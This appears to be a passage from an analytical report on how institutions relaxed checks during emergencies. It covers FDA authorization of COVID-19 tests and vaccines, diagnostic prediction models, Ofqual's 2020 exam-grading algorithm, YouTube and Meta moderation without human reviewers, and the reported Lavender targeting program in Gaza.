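In practice this means much less evidence. Jeff Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, who ran the FDA's work on devices and tests, described the difference in a 2020 article hosted by Friends of Cancer Research, an American research group. A company seeking full approval for a test typically submits about 2,000 pages, but 100 to 200 were enough for a COVID-19 infection test. At first, developers could add virus material to human samples instead of collecting samples from patients. This was quicker but a poorer guide to how the test would perform.

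Authorization keeps some checks in place after release. Test makers must report suspected false results, and the FDA can change or revoke an authorization when new evidence appears.

### One faulty test and no alternative

The emergency initially tightened the rules for some tests. Normally, a laboratory can generally use a test it has developed itself without FDA review. But in emergencies the FDA has generally required laboratories to get authorization for such tests, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation*.

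On February 4, 2020, the FDA authorized an infection test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, one day after receiving the complete application. By February 12, 26 public health laboratories had reported problems with one of the test's components. The FDA assumed that dozens of laboratories were still testing until the CDC told it on February 21 that only seven were. An FDA official who visited the CDC concluded that the test was well designed but had been contaminated during manufacturing. The FDA did not authorize another test until February 29.

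That day the FDA changed its policy to let qualified laboratories start testing patients as soon as they had validated their own tests by checking them against samples with known results. The laboratories then had 15 business days to apply for authorization. Seven laboratories used the policy in its first week, and 245 had done so by May 11.

Javitt, Gibbs and colleagues, who are lawyers and an adviser working with test companies, blame the earlier rule for the lost weeks in *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* (2020). They argue that laboratories were ready to test but the FDA stopped them. The inspector general's findings partly support this. Public health laboratories asked on February 24 for permission to use their own tests, and many laboratories didn't know they could have applied for authorization. But most developers also struggled to get the samples they needed to validate a test, which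 remained scarce until mid-to-late March. Under a looser rule, some of the laboratories that started later could have started earlier, but probably not all of them.

Delaying tests until they were reviewed was harmful because infections were spreading undetected and often no other test was available. But when the FDA analysed 125 applications from laboratories, it found design or validation problems in 82. In most of these cases, it helped the laboratory fix the problem while testing continued. Reviewing tests soon after release was therefore probably better than reviewing them all beforehand or not at all. Cohen and colleagues proposed a similar second review for drugs approved in the December rush.

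### Antibody tests without review

The March 16 policy for antibody tests had no such second review. A company could sell its test without ever applying for authorization if it had validated the test, notified the FDA and included certain warnings with the results, such as a statement that the FDA had not reviewed the test.

The FDA had three reasons for this. *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* (Shah and Shuren, 2020) explained that antibody tests were meant to show how far the virus had spread and whether past infection gave immunity, not to diagnose patients. The policy also limited the tests to laboratories with specialist staff, who were supposed to recognise a bad test. Finally, the FDA wanted to save its reviewers for infection tests, because its microbiology staff normally handled about 100 test applications a year and by spring were receiving more than 100 a month.

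Fierce Biotech reported that 37 commercial makers had told the FDA within two weeks that they planned to sell antibody tests, and that 164 had done so by the end of April. Some were reselling foreign products, and others falsely advertised FDA approval. By May 4 the FDA had authorized only 12 antibody tests. Dropping the review had also weakened monitoring, because makers without an authorization didn't have to meet its conditions on reporting poor performance.

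The FDA had also misjudged how people would use the tests. In a March 31 appeal, 113 members of Congress urged the government to deploy them quickly so that people could prove their immunity (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021, *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*). Nobody yet knew whether antibodies protected people from reinfection, or for how long. The government still required insurers to cover the tests (Oakes, 2021, *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*), and officials promoted them as a way to reopen the economy.

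Limiting the tests to specialist laboratories didn't prevent misuse. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on antibody tests, mistakenly believing they could diagnose current infections. The manufacturer claimed a specificity of 97%, meaning 97% of people without antibodies would correctly test negative. West and colleagues put the true figure close to 20%.

### How accurate the tests were

Laredo's tests were an extreme case. Whitman, Hiatt and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 serology assays reveals a range of test performance*, compared 12 tests available to them in early April, including their own. They used 128 samples from 79 infected patients and 108 samples that blood donors had given before the pandemic. Specificity ranged from 84.3% to 100%. Only four tests, including the researchers' own, had a specificity above 95% and also detected antibodies in over 80% of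 samples taken more than 15 days after symptoms began.

That makes the market look slightly worse than it was. Two other tests had good specificity but detected antibodies in only 15 of the 19 samples taken between days 16 and 20, or 79%. One more correct result would have put each of them above 80%. The 12 tests were also not a random sample of the market. In *Comprehensive, Comparative Evaluation of 35 Manual SARS-CoV-2 Serological Assays*, Dimech, Curley and colleagues (2023) later found an even wider range of specificity, from 56% to 100%, among kits suitable for poorer countries.

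Modest differences in specificity matter a great deal when few people have been infected. Suppose that 1,000 people take a test, that 50 of them have had the virus, and that the test detects 45 of those 50. (These numbers are inventions.)

| Specificity | Correct positives | False positives | Chance that a positive is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.3%, the lowest that Whitman and colleagues found | 45 | 149 | 23% |
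| 95% | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 99% | 45 | 10 | 83% |

With the worst test, more than three-quarters of people who tested positive would not have antibodies. Someone with a false positive might stop taking precautions and catch the virus or pass it on. A person can't tell from a single positive result whether it is false, but researchers estimating how many people in a city have been infected can correct for false positives if they know the test's false positive rate.

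### The review comes back

On May 4, after criticism from Congress and the press, the FDA gave commercial makers 10 business days to apply for authorization, though they could keep selling while they waited. It also set minimum standards, which included detecting at least 90% of people with antibodies (sensitivity) and giving a negative result to at least 95% of people without them (specificity). As the table shows, about half of the positive results from a test that only just met these standards could still be wrong. Shah and Shuren acknowledged the problem and suggested that some people might need two tests.

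The FDA also arranged for the National Cancer Institute, a federal research agency, to check tests independently. This was the first time the federal government had evaluated tests itself to inform FDA authorizations. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications whose tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data.

Javitt and colleagues object that the FDA treated the institute's results as decisive even when a test's maker had data from many more samples. The objection is reasonable, because the institute used only 30 samples with antibodies and 80 without. A test that detects 93% of antibody-positive samples would have about a 15% chance of scoring below 90% on a panel of 30. The evaluations were good at catching very poor tests but less reliable for borderline ones.

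Review before sale did not guarantee quality either. The FDA had authorized an antibody test from Chembio, but revoked the authorization in June after the institute's evaluation and Chembio's own data showed more false results than expected. By February 2021, the FDA had removed 225 tests from the list on its website, but West and colleagues found that it had not recalled inaccurate tests that makers had already sold.

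That month Shuren and Stenzel called the March policy "flawed" and wrote that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have allowed sales without review. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) quotes their editorial at length. The admission is persuasive because officials rarely criticise their own decisions so plainly. But it also suited the FDA, because it supported FDA review of tests before sale at a time when the health department was limiting the agency's power over tests developed by laboratories.

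The accuracy studies independently support that conclusion. A review is worth its delay only if it prevents more harm than the wait causes, and by that standard the FDA should have kept this one. Antibody tests didn't treat anyone, and researchers could have surveyed the population with a few good ones, so a few weeks' delay would have done much less harm than the delay to infection tests did in February. Dropping the review eroded a safety check, but only briefly, since the FDA began to restore it after seven weeks.

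### How vaccine makers saved years

Vaccine development usually takes years, partly because companies wait for one result before paying for the next step. They give the vaccine to a small group to find a safe dose (phase 1), study the immune response in a larger group (phase 2), then compare it with a placebo in thousands of people (phase 3). They usually start large-scale production only when they are confident the vaccine works.

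In 2020 vaccine developers overlapped the phases of their trials. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose on March 16, the day the FDA opened the market to antibody tests. It began phase 2 in late May, less than two weeks after announcing its first partial results from phase 1. It began phase 3 on July 27, while phase 2 was still running. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech combined the phases in a single trial and also began the large final stage on July 27.

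Companies also started production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The US government paid for much of this and promised to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer if the FDA authorized the vaccine. If a vaccine had failed, the doses would have been wasted, but nobody outside the trials would have received them. Overlapping the trial phases put volunteers at some extra risk, because thousands of people received a vaccine before researchers had finished studying the first few hundred.

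Some of the speed had other causes. Scientists had already studied related coronaviruses, and Moderna and BioNTech had spent years developing vaccines made from messenger RNA, the genetic instructions that cells use to make proteins. The epidemic also shortened the trials, because a vaccine trial needs a certain number of participants to catch the disease, and in autumn 2020 that happened quickly.

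The trials remained large, and chance decided who received the vaccine and who received the placebo.

| | Pfizer and BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | about 44,000 | about 30,000 |
| COVID-19 cases in the placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| COVID-19 cases in the vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| Reduction in cases | 95% | 94% |
| Date of authorization in 2020 | December 11 | December 18 |

With half of the volunteers in each group, chance could not plausibly explain differences this large.

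### Two months of follow-up

The main dispute was over how long to monitor volunteers for side effects. In its October guidance, the FDA asked for a median follow-up of at least two months after the final dose, meaning at least half of the volunteers had to be followed that long. It also asked for at least five severe COVID-19 cases in the placebo group, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2020), and for safety data on more than 3,000 vaccinated people, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2020).

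Krause and Gruber (2020), both senior vaccine reviewers at the FDA, gave the reasons for the two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Harmful effects of vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so two months would give doctors time to notice and investigate them. A shorter trial might also miss a rapid loss of protection, because the body's first antibodies peak within two to four weeks. The FDA generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up for full approval. Krause and Gruber accepted that there were arguments for a longer wait, since some of the vaccines used new technology, but they thought the emergency justified two months.

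The White House reportedly blocked the guidance in September. Pharmaceutical Executive wrote that the administration's opposition delayed it by several weeks, though two unnamed officials told New Hampshire Public Radio that nobody had blocked it. On October 6 the FDA included its advice in public briefing documents for a meeting of its outside advisers. It issued the guidance itself hours later, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). That night President Trump called the new rules a "political hit job" in a tweet quoted by Roll Call. The election might have affected the FDA much as its legal deadlines for reviewing drugs do, but the agency did not authorize a vaccine before it.

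The wait meant that some of the people at greatest risk were vaccinated later. Pfizer announced its first results on November 9 and applied for authorization on November 20, once it had enough follow-up data. The requirement therefore delayed its application by about 11 days, or longer if Pfizer would otherwise have analysed its results sooner. In the 100 days after the election, the United States reported about 248,000 COVID-19 deaths, according to CNN's *February 13 coronavirus news* (2021), or roughly 17,000 a week. The wait led to far fewer than 17,000 deaths for each week of delay, because there were few doses at first and a vaccine takes weeks to protect people.

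The argument for waiting rests on how many people would receive the vaccine. If a vaccine caused a serious illness in 1 in 1,000 people in the second month after vaccination, and 100 million people received it before anyone noticed, 100,000 would fall ill. In a trial like Pfizer's, about 22,000 people received the vaccine, and following half of them for two months would reveal about 11 cases. Past experience suggested that such a late effect was unlikely, but even a 5% chance of it would mean 5,000 expected illnesses, and a scandal could have put many people off every COVID-19 vaccine. The two-month delay was probably worthwhile, though its benefit depends on risks that nobody could measure at the time. Waiting another four months to reach the usual standard for approval would have been much harder to justify as deaths rose.

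### Harms too rare for the trials to find

Later monitoring did find serious side effects. Both messenger RNA vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. By June 2021 the CDC had recorded about 40 cases per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29, or 1 in 25,000. At that rate, researchers would have expected fewer than one case in Pfizer's trial even if all 22,000 people who received the vaccine had been in this group.

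The FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in February 2021 after a trial of about 44,000 people. The vaccine caused a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder, and in April federal officials recommended pausing its use after finding six cases among nearly seven million doses. They lifted the pause 10 days later and added a warning. In 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another COVID-19 vaccine.

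Both problems usually appeared within weeks of a dose, and the trials were too small to catch them, so a few more months of follow-up would probably have missed them too. The speed of the trials therefore doesn't explain why these harms went unnoticed before authorization. Only monitoring after release could find them, and the pause shows that this monitoring was working.

One check did weaken after the vaccines were authorized. Krause and Gruber had wanted the trials to keep their placebo groups so that researchers could continue to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but Pfizer and Moderna soon offered their vaccines to volunteers who had received the placebo. This was fair to the volunteers, but it made the vaccines' long-term effects harder to measure. The FDA still required more follow-up for full approval, which it gave Pfizer's vaccine in August 2021.

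### Why the vaccines received more scrutiny

Government contracts allowed vaccine makers to spend heavily before they had a product to sell, which helped them move quickly without relying on early sales. Most makers of antibody tests earned nothing until they sold one. A firm could also enter the antibody test market cheaply by importing another company's kit, but few companies could run a vaccine trial with 30,000 volunteers. As a result, the FDA had a handful of experienced vaccine makers to supervise and more than 160 sellers of antibody tests.

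Vaccines also had a clearer measure of success, because researchers could count how many people in each trial group fell ill. Researchers had no agreed reference test to compare antibody tests with, and even a perfectly accurate result didn't tell people whether they were immune.

For vaccines, the FDA already had specialist reviewers, a committee of outside advisers and systems for collecting reports of side effects. It had no equivalent for checking antibody tests. The National Cancer Institute could help only because one of its laboratories already studied antibodies to human papillomavirus, a cause of cervical cancer, and could switch to COVID-19. By May 4, when well over 100 antibody tests were already on sale, the institute had sent the FDA results for 13.

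Finally, the FDA published its vaccine standards before the trial results arrived, so the public would have noticed if the agency had lowered them to meet a political deadline. The drug industry also supported clear standards. Antibody tests drew similar public scrutiny only after they were on the market.

The two products differed in all these ways at once, so it is impossible to say which difference mattered most. How dangerous the FDA thought each product was may have mattered as much as any of them. The danger of a vaccine harming healthy people was obvious, while a blood test for specialist laboratories seemed safe enough to leave alone.

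## Algorithms put to use in 2020: diagnosis, exam grades and content moderation

The pandemic also left institutions short of the information and staff they normally use to make decisions. Some hospitals had too few virus tests, England cancelled its school exams, and social media companies sent home the staff who review videos and posts. Algorithms filled part of each gap, and some were checked much more than others.

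### Reading chest scans

The standard test for COVID-19 detects the virus's genetic material in a swab. Where these tests were scarce, a chest X-ray or CT scan could also reveal the disease, and doctors sometimes saw signs of it in patients whose first swab had been negative. Researchers rushed to train programs to detect COVID-19 in these images. A program derived a rule from labelled images of patients with and without the disease, and the researchers then tested the rule on other images.

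In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed the papers on such programs that appeared between January 1 and October 3, 2020. Some of the programs predicted how ill a patient would become.

| Stage of the review | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 2,212 |
| Relevant title or summary | 415 |
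| Relevant after a full reading | 319 |
| Enough detail to assess the method | 61 |
| Program fit for use on patients | 0 |

Most papers were excluded because they left out basic information, such as how the researchers had prepared the images or chosen the final version of the program. Roberts and colleagues point out that some of these programs may have been good. But without that information, a hospital couldn't have checked them either.

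In many of the 61 remaining papers, the images of sick and healthy people came from different places. Sixteen papers took their comparison group from a collection of pneumonia X-rays, usually without mentioning that the patients in it were children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. A program can score very well on such images by distinguishing children from adults, but still be useless in a ward where all the patients are adults.

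An experiment that Roberts and colleagues cite shows how strong these irrelevant clues can be. The experimenters removed the lungs from X-rays and tested whether a program could identify which collection each image came from. The score was the chance that it would rank a random image from the right collection above a random image from another, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The program scored between 0.92 and 0.9997. With the lungs still removed, it scored 0.68 at diagnosing COVID-19.

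A program may also associate severe disease with the angle of the X-ray, because patients too ill to stand are X-rayed from the front instead of the back.

Testing on images from another hospital would expose many of these faults, but only 12 of the 61 papers included such a test. In one other paper, the researchers thought they had done this, but the public collection they tested on already contained both of the collections they had used for training. Several public collections overlapped in this way because people had merged old ones and released them under new names.

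Roberts and colleagues blame urgency for some of the worst choices of data, and misuse of the methods for other faults. Both explanations are plausible, but the review doesn't compare these papers with papers from a calmer year, so it can't show how much worse the emergency made the research.

### Predicting who would get worse

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a running review of a wider range of models, last updated in 2022. Many of these models used ordinary patient data, such as age and blood results. The reviewers had counted 125 diagnostic models, 75 of them based on images, when they stopped tracking diagnostic models because virus tests had become widely available after the summer of 2020. By the time the test shortage ended, Roberts and colleagues had found no diagnostic program worth using.

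The final update therefore concentrates on models that predict how the disease will develop, for example which patients will need intensive care. It covers 606 assessments, 381 of new models and 225 of existing models tested on other patients. The reviewers rated 545 assessments (90%) at high risk of bias, which means that flaws in the study have probably made the model look better than it is. They rated only 29 (5%) at low risk. The most common problems were too few patients (67%) and poor or incomplete measurement of accuracy (56%).

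Even studies at low risk of bias could overstate how well a model performed. In these studies, new models scored between 0.77 and 0.93 on the scale described above. Models that researchers tested on patients elsewhere scored only 0.56 to 0.78. Five models performed adequately in the better studies.

These research failures harm patients only if a doctor acts on the results. About four in ten of the new models came in a form doctors could use, such as an online calculator or a chart, but the review doesn't record how many doctors used them. The number of bad models is therefore a poor measure of the danger to patients.

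### A warning score already in hospitals

Epic Systems supplies the patient-record software in many American hospitals. Its deterioration index is a model that recalculates a score every 15 minutes to warn staff that a patient may soon need intensive care or die. More than 100 hospitals had it, and many used it to help manage COVID-19 patients. Epic had built the model before the disease existed, but the emergency gave doctors a reason to rely on it. No one outside the company had published a test of it.

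Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, ran that test after hospitals had begun relying on the score. They studied 392 COVID-19 admissions at the University of Michigan between March and May 2020. In 103 of these, the patient later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The index scored a respectable 0.79, and its predictions didn't differ by race or sex.

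An index score of about 69 or more flagged 14% of the patients, or about 55 people, and about 41 of them deteriorated, typically a day after the warning. But the same threshold missed about 62 of the 103 patients who deteriorated. The index could therefore help doctors decide whom to watch more closely, but a low score was a bad reason to stop watching a patient.

A second study, *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* (Mu and colleagues, 2022), was less encouraging. It found that Epic's index scored only 0.63 at picking out high-risk COVID-19 patients in their first five days in hospital. Another index, MCURES, scored 0.80 on the same task. Adding chest X-rays raised Epic's score only to 0.66.

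### Exam grades without exams

English students take GCSE exams at about 16 and A levels at about 18, and universities use A-level grades to choose students. On March 18, 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams. Teachers instead estimated the grade each student would have earned and ranked the students in each subject.

The exam regulator, Ofqual, decided that it couldn't use the teachers' grades as they were. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), those grades would have raised the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Teachers told Ofqual that they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, and there had been no time to train teachers to a common standard.

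Ofqual therefore used the teachers' rankings but ignored their grades, except in small classes. Its method started from the school's results in the subject over the previous three years, then adjusted them if the 2020 students had better or worse GCSE results than earlier ones. The adjustment relied on national records of how students with similar GCSE results had done. In Ofqual's example subject, 79% of students in the top tenth by GCSE results got an A or better, compared with 7% in the fifth tenth.

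Take a class of 20. (The numbers are inventions, and the table leaves out the A* grade.)

| | A or above | B or above | C or above | D or above | E or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School's results over the past three years | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| What national records predict for those past students | 18% | 46% | 78% | 94% | 100% |
| What national records predict for this year's students | 23% | 51% | 83% | 94% | 100% |
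| Adjusted prediction for this year | 25% | 55% | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Number of students out of 20 | 5 | 11 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

This year's students have slightly better GCSE results than their predecessors, so the share expected to get an A or above, based on national records, is 5 percentage points higher. Ofqual adds those 5 points to the school's past rate of 20%. If some students' GCSE records were missing, the adjustment would be proportionally smaller.

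Suppose the teacher had given the 20 students eight As, seven Bs and five Cs. The top five students in the teacher's ranking now get an A, the next six a B, the next six a C, the next two a D, and the last an E. Ten students end up with a lower grade than the teacher gave them, and the student in last place drops from a C to an E. That student gets an E because one student in 20 had received one in earlier years, not because of anything in their own work.

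Finally, Ofqual shifted the grade boundaries across the country to keep national results in line with its predictions. Students closest to a boundary were the first to change grade.

### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

Past results are a poor guide when a school has only a few students in a subject. If all three students who took Latin last year got As, that is little help in predicting the grades of the two taking it now. Ofqual used only the teachers' grades for the smallest groups, a mix of those grades and the statistical prediction for slightly larger ones, and only the prediction for the rest.

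It measured group size as the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry over the past years, an average weighted towards the smaller number (1 divided by the sum of 0.5/this year's entry and 0.5/past entry). Teachers' grades stood if the result was below 5 and had no effect if it was above 15. A school with five students this year and 15 over the previous three years would score 7.5, and its teachers' grades would count for three-quarters of the result. If numbers were steady from year to year, a class of three received its teachers' grades unchanged, while teachers' grades had no effect in a class of ten.

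The rule was statistically sensible, but it treated students unequally. Because teachers' grades were generally generous, a student in a tiny class was likely to do better than an equally good student in a large one. In 2019, 18.5% of A-level entries came from groups at or below 15 on Ofqual's measure. Ofqual saw the problem in advance. In a simulation in which teachers overrated 30% of students by one grade, the rule raised the share of A-level entries at grade A or above by 0.9 percentage points overall, but by 5 points in German. Ofqual could have cancelled out the inflation by marking down larger classes, but that would have penalised their students for other schools' generosity.

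### How accurate the grades were

Ofqual lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted, mostly by one grade. The share of entries graded A or above still rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019.

Nobody can say how many of the lowered grades were wrong, because the exams never took place. Ofqual tested its method on data from 2019, when students' exam grades were known. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject, the method came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual also found that the method gave exactly the right grade roughly as often as ordinary examiners agree with a senior examiner.

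This makes the method look better than it was. Being within one grade is a loose standard when a university has asked for an A and the student gets a B. More importantly, schools hadn't ranked their students in 2019, so the test assumed they would have ranked everyone correctly. Teachers make mistakes, especially between students of similar ability or in different classes, so accuracy in 2020 was probably lower. The comparison with examiners also leaves out that a second examiner can re-mark a misjudged script, while a student with a calculated grade had no script to re-mark.

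Ofqual checked carefully for bias against groups and found little. In GCSE English language, for example, a school with 10 percentage points more girls than average could expect the method to underestimate its share of passes at grade 4 or above by less than one percentage point. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the gap between teachers' grades and calculated grades was similar for richer and poorer students. Richer students lost slightly more at the top grades, and poorer students lost slightly more at lower grades.

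But a method can be fair to a group on average and still be badly wrong about an individual. Suppose nobody at a school had earned an A* in a subject for three years, and this year's class had much the same GCSE results as earlier ones. The method would predict no A*s, so even a brilliant student ranked top would almost certainly be denied one. A school-level test can't detect this, because one student barely changes a school's average.

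Students received their A-level results on August 13, and the calculated grades lasted four days. Ofqual later wrote in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* that the process "did not command public confidence". Students then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). That protected people like the brilliant student, but it brought back the problem Ofqual had set out to solve. At least 13.9% of A-level entries now had an A*, and a student's grade depended partly on how generous the school had been.

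### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube normally uses software to flag videos that may break its rules, and human reviewers then judge them. In a typical quarter, the reviewers clear millions of wrongly flagged videos. In March 2020, YouTube sent many of these reviewers home to protect them from the virus.

YouTube then had to choose between leaving harmful videos online and removing videos that broke no rules. Suppose the software flags 100 videos, 80 of which break the rules (these numbers are also invented). A full team of reviewers removes the 80 and clears the other 20. If there are only enough reviewers to check 40, chosen at random, YouTube can either leave the remaining 60 online, including 48 harmful ones, or let the software remove all 100, including 20 that broke no rules. Removing all 100 is the better choice unless one wrongful removal does more than 2.4 times as much harm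 as one harmful video left online.

YouTube said in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it had knowingly removed too much content to protect viewers. It accepted the most errors in violent extremism and child safety, where it thought a missed video would do the most damage. The table combines figures for the first half of 2020 from Tubefilter (2020) and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* with earlier reinstatement figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

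| | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals by uploaders | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos put back after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Appeals succeeded twice as often, which is good evidence that the software made more mistakes when it worked alone. This doesn't show that half of all removals were mistakes, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they are in the right. Uploaders appealed against fewer than 3% of removals. At least 161,000 videos were probably removed wrongly, and the true number could be far higher.

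YouTube kept some protection for uploaders. A removal normally counts as a "strike" against the uploader, but YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes when no person had looked at the video. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. In effect, it moved human review from before the removal to after it, much as the FDA let laboratories start using infection tests before it had reviewed them. But the FDA reviewed their applications whether or not anyone complained, whereas YouTube reviewed a removal only if the uploader appealed. An appeal also can't restore the viewers that a topical video lost while it was offline.

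By September, after about six months of the emergency arrangement, YouTube was bringing human reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the machines couldn't be as precise as people. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes the newspaper's report, which described the software as an overzealous censor.

### What Meta could no longer measure

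Facebook, as Meta was then called, also sent its reviewers home in March. Its results varied much more by subject. The company's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reported action on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook between April and June, up from 9.6 million in the previous quarter. Action on suicide and self-injury content fell because the company relied heavily on people to judge it.

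The lack of reviewers can't explain all of the fall in Facebook's action on suicide and self-injury content. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports that the company acted on 5 million pieces in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Most of the drop came in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work until March. Instagram, which the same company owns, provides better evidence that reviewers made a difference. Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) shows that action on this content there rose from 277,400 pieces in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third. By then, reviewers had partly returned, and the company was giving them the most sensitive material first. Some of the rise may still reflect better software or more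 posts.

The increase in hate-speech removals lasted into the third quarter, when Facebook acted on 22.1 million pieces of content, almost as many as in the second. That fits the company's explanation that it had expanded and improved its detection software, partly before the reviewers left. But the count doesn't show how many of the removals were correct.

For much of this period, Meta also lost the means to measure its errors. It often couldn't offer users an appeal, though they could still say that they disagreed, and it reviewed many of those cases. It also stopped estimating how often people saw violent or sexual material on Facebook, because it had assigned its remaining reviewers to removing content. YouTube's errors are visible because it kept its appeals running, so the fact that Meta published fewer signs of error is no reason to think it made fewer errors.

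The company may have been right to cut measurement for a few weeks, when it needed every reviewer to look for posts about suicide. But without measurement, nobody can tell whether the emergency arrangement worked. The company could have estimated an error rate by having a person check even a small random sample of removals each week.

### Would the same tools have failed in an ordinary year?

The best later evidence on diagnosis is *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), which combined independent tests of Epic's models. In one study at the University of Michigan, Epic's deterioration index scored 0.80 for both COVID-19 patients and others, which suggests that using it on a new disease was not a serious mistake. Across seven studies and about 543,000 hospital stays, most of them not for COVID-19,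 the index averaged 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Epic had reported from its own tests.

The index may even have been more useful during the crisis, because an alarm is more likely to be right when many patients are in danger. At Yale New Haven hospitals, where only a few per cent of surgical patients deteriorated, 14% of alarms at a score of 54 were correct. Among Singh and colleagues' COVID-19 patients, 74% were correct at a score of 69. The higher threshold and the much larger share of patients who became critically ill each explain part of that gap.

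Hospitals also adopt weak tools when there is no emergency, as they did with Epic's other models. Epic's sepsis model is meant to detect a life-threatening reaction to infection in any inpatient. Epic reported a score between 0.76 and 0.83, but independent tests averaged 0.65, and at one hospital the model scored 0.54, barely better than chance. Its model for predicting death within a year or so of care also scored lower than advertised, at 0.76 rather than 0.89. Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, and a model that works there may not work elsewhere. In all these cases, the missing check was a test on the hospital's own patients, which hospitals were already skipping before COVID-19.

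Good work was still possible despite the urgency. *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model for adults hospitalised* describes a model that British researchers built using data from 74,944 patients admitted between February and August 2020. They chose the possible warning signs in advance, tested the model across eight regions of the health service, and then tested it on London patients kept out of the earlier work. It is one of the five models that Wynants and colleagues found adequate. The researchers had a network of 260 hospitals collecting data in the same way, while many of the teams working on chest scans had only the images they could download.

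Haste did more damage in the exam case, although Ofqual wasn't careless. It compared several methods on old data and published hundreds of pages about the one it chose. With another year, it could have asked teachers to rank their students before a normal exam and checked how often they were right. But more time wouldn't have solved the deeper problem, which was that there were no exam answers to mark in 2020. Exam boards use similar statistical predictions every year to keep national standards steady, but each student's answers normally decide that student's grade.

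YouTube's software had the same weakness before the pandemic. One in four appeals succeeded even in the first three months of 2020, when reviewers were at work for most of that period. The company already knew that human reviewers had to clear millions of wrongly flagged videos each quarter, and the emergency removed those reviewers.

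## Military AI under wartime pressure

Checking a decision afterwards is much less useful in war, because an army can't undo an air strike in the way that YouTube could restore a video its software had wrongly removed. But waiting can also lead to deaths, so military officials may have a better reason to hurry than most companies do.

Armies keep most of their testing secret. Evidence on Israel comes largely from unnamed officers whose accounts the army denies, while evidence on the United States comes mainly from official orders and audits.

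### How Lavender reportedly came into wide use

On October 7, 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. Israel responded with a war in Gaza that began with heavy bombing. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the online magazine +972, Abraham (2024) reported that the army had used a program of that name to identify suspected militants as targets. The sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

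These officers said that in earlier wars the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to confirm the person's rank, find the address and phone number, and find out when the person was home. Officers could do this for a few dozen targets. After October 7 the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target for such strikes. That meant tens of thousands of people, far more than its staff could investigate.

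Lavender learned what known militants had in common, such as their patterns of communication, and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets contained 37,000 people.

At first the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers rely on the list without examining the evidence behind it. A senior officer, called B. in the article, described spending about 20 seconds on each name to check only that the target was a man, because Hamas's military wing has no women. Officers still had to consider how many civilians a strike might kill.

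One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review the whole list in about 206 hours. At an hour per name, 100 officers working ten hours a day would need more than five weeks.

### What the accuracy check missed

If the sample contained 300 names, it was large enough to give the 90% result a margin of error of only 3 or 4 percentage points. But the result applied only to the threshold that officers were using at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked people with lower ratings, and that under broader definitions of a militant the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. The error rate among these extra people was probably higher than 10%.

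The check also measured whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, not whether a bomb would hit that person. B. said most mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Checking that the target was male would catch none of these mistakes.

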